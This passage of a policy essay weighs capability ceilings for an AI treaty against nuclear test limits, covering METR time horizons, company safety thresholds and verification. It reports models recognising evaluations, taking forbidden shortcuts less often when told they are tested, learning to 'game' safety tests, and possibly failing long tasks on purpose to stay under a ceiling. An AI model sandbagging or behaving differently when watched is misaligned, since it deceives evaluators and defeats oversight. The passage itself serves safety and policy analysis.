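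A few failures might be enough to lower a model's measured horizon. METR put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon at 59 minutes in March 2025. The model succeeded on almost 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours but failed every task lasting two to four hours, which pulled the whole curve down. *How to game the METR plot* discusses this case and criticizes people for drawing large conclusions from 14 tasks. Under a treaty, a model could bring its measured horizon below a limit by deliberately failing a handful of long tasks.

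### Models that notice the test

A model would have to recognize a test before it could fail on purpose. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 and published its findings in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that in 96% of cases in one test, the model considered whether it was being evaluated.

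Anthropic's own figures are lower, but they come from different tests. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* gives about 29% of transcripts for an earlier model, Mythos Preview. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic reported that awareness of being tested affected a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company did not report how much the behavior changed or in which direction.

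Other experiments have tried to measure the effect. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models behaved in OpenAI's safety tests and in real use. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed the results substantially, and a false explanation moved them in the opposite direction from a true one. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, added one line to a task saying that it was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. Fable 5.2, the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 but with stricter safeguards, took forbidden shortcuts in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. Its predecessor's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the result, which comes from a single task, very tentative.

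A model that raises the possibility of being tested does not necessarily behave differently, so the 96% figure alone doesn't make the institute's results worthless. These experiments also measured how well models behaved, while a capability ceiling depends on how much they can do. But the purpose of a treaty test would be public knowledge, and models could learn it from their training data. OpenAI's results suggest that recognizing a test's purpose is what changes a model's behavior. Apollo Research (2026), a safety laboratory, expects the problem to become harder to detect as models get better at concealment.

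In June, Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that Chinese models had gone from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the level of American models within months.

### Company thresholds

Several AI companies already use capability thresholds as triggers in their safety policies. When a model reaches one, the company is supposed to add safeguards, such as tighter security or filters on dangerous requests, but it may keep developing stronger models.

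Anthropic's tests for biological risk show how much judgment is involved. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from an exercise in which people used Mythos 5.2 to work on a scenario about bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Thirteen of the 16 participants said they could not have finished within the 16-hour limit without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still overestimated how new its ideas were. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not reached its second biology threshold. Mowshowitz agreed, but complained that outsiders could not tell what higher number would have reached it. A company can base a safety policy on such a judgment, but rival governments could not use it to decide whether one of them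 had broken a treaty.

A finding of higher risk doesn't necessarily stop a release either. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 even though its report on them cited recent incidents and raised the estimated risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behavior from "very low" to "low".

Anthropic also has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company reaches it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the work, and AI is a plausible cause. In early November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this condition. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) then gave a central estimate that progress had roughly doubled in speed, with a range of about 1.3 to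 3 times, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, concluded that Anthropic had already met the threshold.

In its safety report on Mythos 5.2, Anthropic decided that the model did not trigger a related autonomy threshold. Mowshowitz objected, citing METR's estimate. But on 10 November, the company told investors that it had met the threshold for accelerated research. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build, not on observations of current models. The policy did not require it to stop training.

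The word "expect" lets the threshold take effect before the dangerous system exists, which a treaty ceiling would also need to do. But it also requires someone to trust a forecast, and here the company made the forecast about itself. A treaty based only on observed progress would be hard to apply too, because METR's range runs from well below twofold to well above it. The two sides could argue about such a result for as long as Washington and Moscow argued about the size of Soviet tests.

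The parties to a treaty would probably also have less evidence to argue from. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. Under a treaty, those developers' governments would be asking to see that evidence.

### Why one excessive nuclear test was tolerable

The two governments that agreed to the 150-kiloton limit could also confirm a result only after the test, and they tolerated an occasional slight excess. They could accept this because an explosion destroys the device and a new warhead was still years from service. An AI model that exceeds a ceiling, however, still exists after its test and is ready for use.

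Monitoring a nuclear test did not change the explosion's yield. Inspectors measuring an AI model's capabilities would need access to the model itself, and they would have to consider whether it was performing below its full ability during the evaluation.

One breach of a capability ceiling might be tolerable if the parties set the ceiling well below the level they consider dangerous. They could require developers to keep each new model isolated until testers had finished, and to delete any model that exceeded the ceiling. These rules would deal with accidental breaches, but they would do much less about a government that wanted to keep the model, because inspectors would have to establish that no copy remained.

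### Using both kinds of limit

A compute limit and a capability ceiling fail in different ways, which is a good reason to combine them. The compute limit applies before training starts and restricts how far one run can overshoot the ceiling. Tests can show whether better methods have made the same amount of compute more dangerous. Regulators could, for example, let developers increase training compute in small steps, and approve each step only if the last model had tested safely below the ceiling. European law already combines the two in a milder form, since the Commission can consider a model's abilities as well as its compute.

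Neither limit would cover a secret model trained at a hidden site, because inspectors would not get to test it. The Institute for Security and Technology argues for relying less on tests before release and more on staged release and continuous monitoring. This approach could reveal abilities the tests had missed, but only after people had begun to use the model.

The capability ceiling would also need a wide margin. If the upper end of the error range is 5.5 times the estimate, as it was for Opus 4.6, a model would have to measure about 7 hours or less for inspectors to be reasonably sure that it was under a 40-hour ceiling. At the current rate of progress, models would go from 7 hours to 40 in about nine months. Opus 4.6 was already above 7 hours in March 2026, when it measured 12.
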